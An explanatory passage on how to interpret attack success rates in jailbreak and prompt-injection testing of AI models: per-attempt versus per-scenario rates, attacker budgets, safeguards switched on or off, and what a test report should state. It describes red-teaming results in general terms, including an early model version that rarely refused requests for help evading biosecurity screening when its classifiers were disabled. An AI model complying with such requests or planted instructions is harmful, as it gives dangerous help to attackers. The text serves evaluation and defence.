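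The attack success rates don't show that GPT-6 Sol is twelve times as robust as Gemini 4 Argon, because GPT-6 Sol's 2.87% is probably a share of attempts, while Gemini 4 Argon's figure is a share of scenarios after up to 320 queries. If every independent try in every scenario had a 2.87% chance of success against GPT-6 Sol, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding within 24 tries. The true chance could be much lower, for the reasons given above, but it can't be worked out from the 2.87%.

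Fable 5's 0.41% is more likely to be the share of all attempts that succeeded than the share of scenarios in which at least one did. A per-scenario rate of 0.41% would require at least 241 scenarios, since one success in 240 rounds to 0.42%, and with 200 attempts at each, that would be a very large test. An attacker with 200 tries could therefore have succeeded in far more than 0.41% of the scenarios. The same review gives 2.09% for Opus 4.8, and the fivefold improvement is probably real if Anthropic used the same attacker and scenarios for both models.

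The Opus 4.6 figures are the most informative in the table because they show the effects of the setting, the budget and the safeguards separately. However, they may rest on few scenarios. The rates of 78.6% and 57.1% match 11 and 8 successes out of 14, and if there were only 14 scenarios, the safeguards made the difference in three of them.

The newest models don't necessarily continue the trend towards lower attack success rates. Before release, OpenAI noticed that the GPT-6.2 models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks and adjusted what the models refuse. Mowshowitz thinks this partly solved the problem. After such a fix, a good score on the same test is weaker evidence that a model resists jailbreaks.

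### The model and the product

Several figures in the table describe a model without the protections it has when deployed, which can include filters, a system prompt with safety instructions, limits on what tools can do, and staff who close suspicious accounts. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products with the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. A success rate for "the model" in those areas could therefore misrepresent either product.

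A system prompt can affect test results. Anthropic's September 2026 card reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but that it handled them better when tested on Anthropic's website, where the model has safety instructions. The card also reports that Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. A model could still have many less serious jailbreaks, so this finding doesn't establish a low attack success rate.

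Testing only the finished product can miss problems in the model that the safeguards hide. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested versions of the model with different safeguards. With OpenAI's biological classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading screening, although earlier OpenAI models had refused them under similar conditions. All the versions with full production safeguards refused throughout. SecureBio told OpenAI about the early version's results, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request.

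A test of the product alone would have found no failures before or after the repair, because the classifiers blocked every attack. The model itself would have refused few of the requests that got past them. These were requests for dangerous help, not prompt injections, but the email assistant could have the same problem if a filter blocked every planted instruction in the test and the model would have followed them all without it.

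Testing with the safeguards off doesn't show how safe the deployed product is. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) measured whether the models could break into a simulated company network, and states that its results don't reflect performance in public deployment because OpenAI's cyber safeguards were disabled. Disabling them made sense for measuring what the models can do, but a developer who also wants to know how safe the product is needs to repeat the test with them on.

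A product can be less safe than the model it is built on, because the firm that builds it adds tools, long documents and sources of untrusted text that the model's developer never tested. In VentureBeat's figures for Opus 4.6, no attacks succeeded in a constrained coding environment, but 17.8% of attempts succeeded through a graphical interface. The coding result is therefore a poor guide to the risk for an agent that browses the web.

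Neither kind of test gives the probability that someone will break into a particular firm's system. As TechRepublic points out, OpenAI's percentages measure successful attempts in its test environments. The number of real break-ins also depends on how many people attack, how skilled they are, how often they can try and what the agent can do once fooled. So a payroll agent with a 0.1% attack success rate could be a bigger worry than a recipe assistant with a 20% rate.

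### What a report should state

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends publishing records of individual attempts and failure rates at several budgets. Other details are just as necessary for a reader who wants to interpret a success rate:

- The target: the model's version, its instructions and tools, and which safeguards were on.
- The attacker: the model or people used, what they knew about the defence, what feedback they received, and whether they developed their attacks against this target or an earlier one.
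- The scenarios: how many there were, where they came from, what the attacker had to achieve in each, and whether the developer had used any of them in training.
- The budget: how many tries the attacker had per scenario, and whether the target remembered earlier ones.
- The counts: successes and totals, both per attempt and per scenario, with separate figures for the most harmful goals.
- The judge: its rule for success, and its error rates on a sample that people have checked.
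- The missing attempts: attacker refusals, service errors and replies that the judge couldn't score.
- The uncertainty: a confidence interval that treats repeated tries at one scenario as related.
- The cost: how many ordinary tasks the target still completed, and how many harmless requests it refused.

With the email assistant's filter on, an attacker that could read its replies had up to 50 tries at each of 300 new scenarios, stopping after a success. The attacker succeeded in 6 scenarios, or 2.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 4.3%. It made 14,840 attempts, so the rate per attempt was 0.04%. A headline could accurately report either rate, but the per-attempt rate might make the assistant seem fifty times safer to a customer who saw only that figure.
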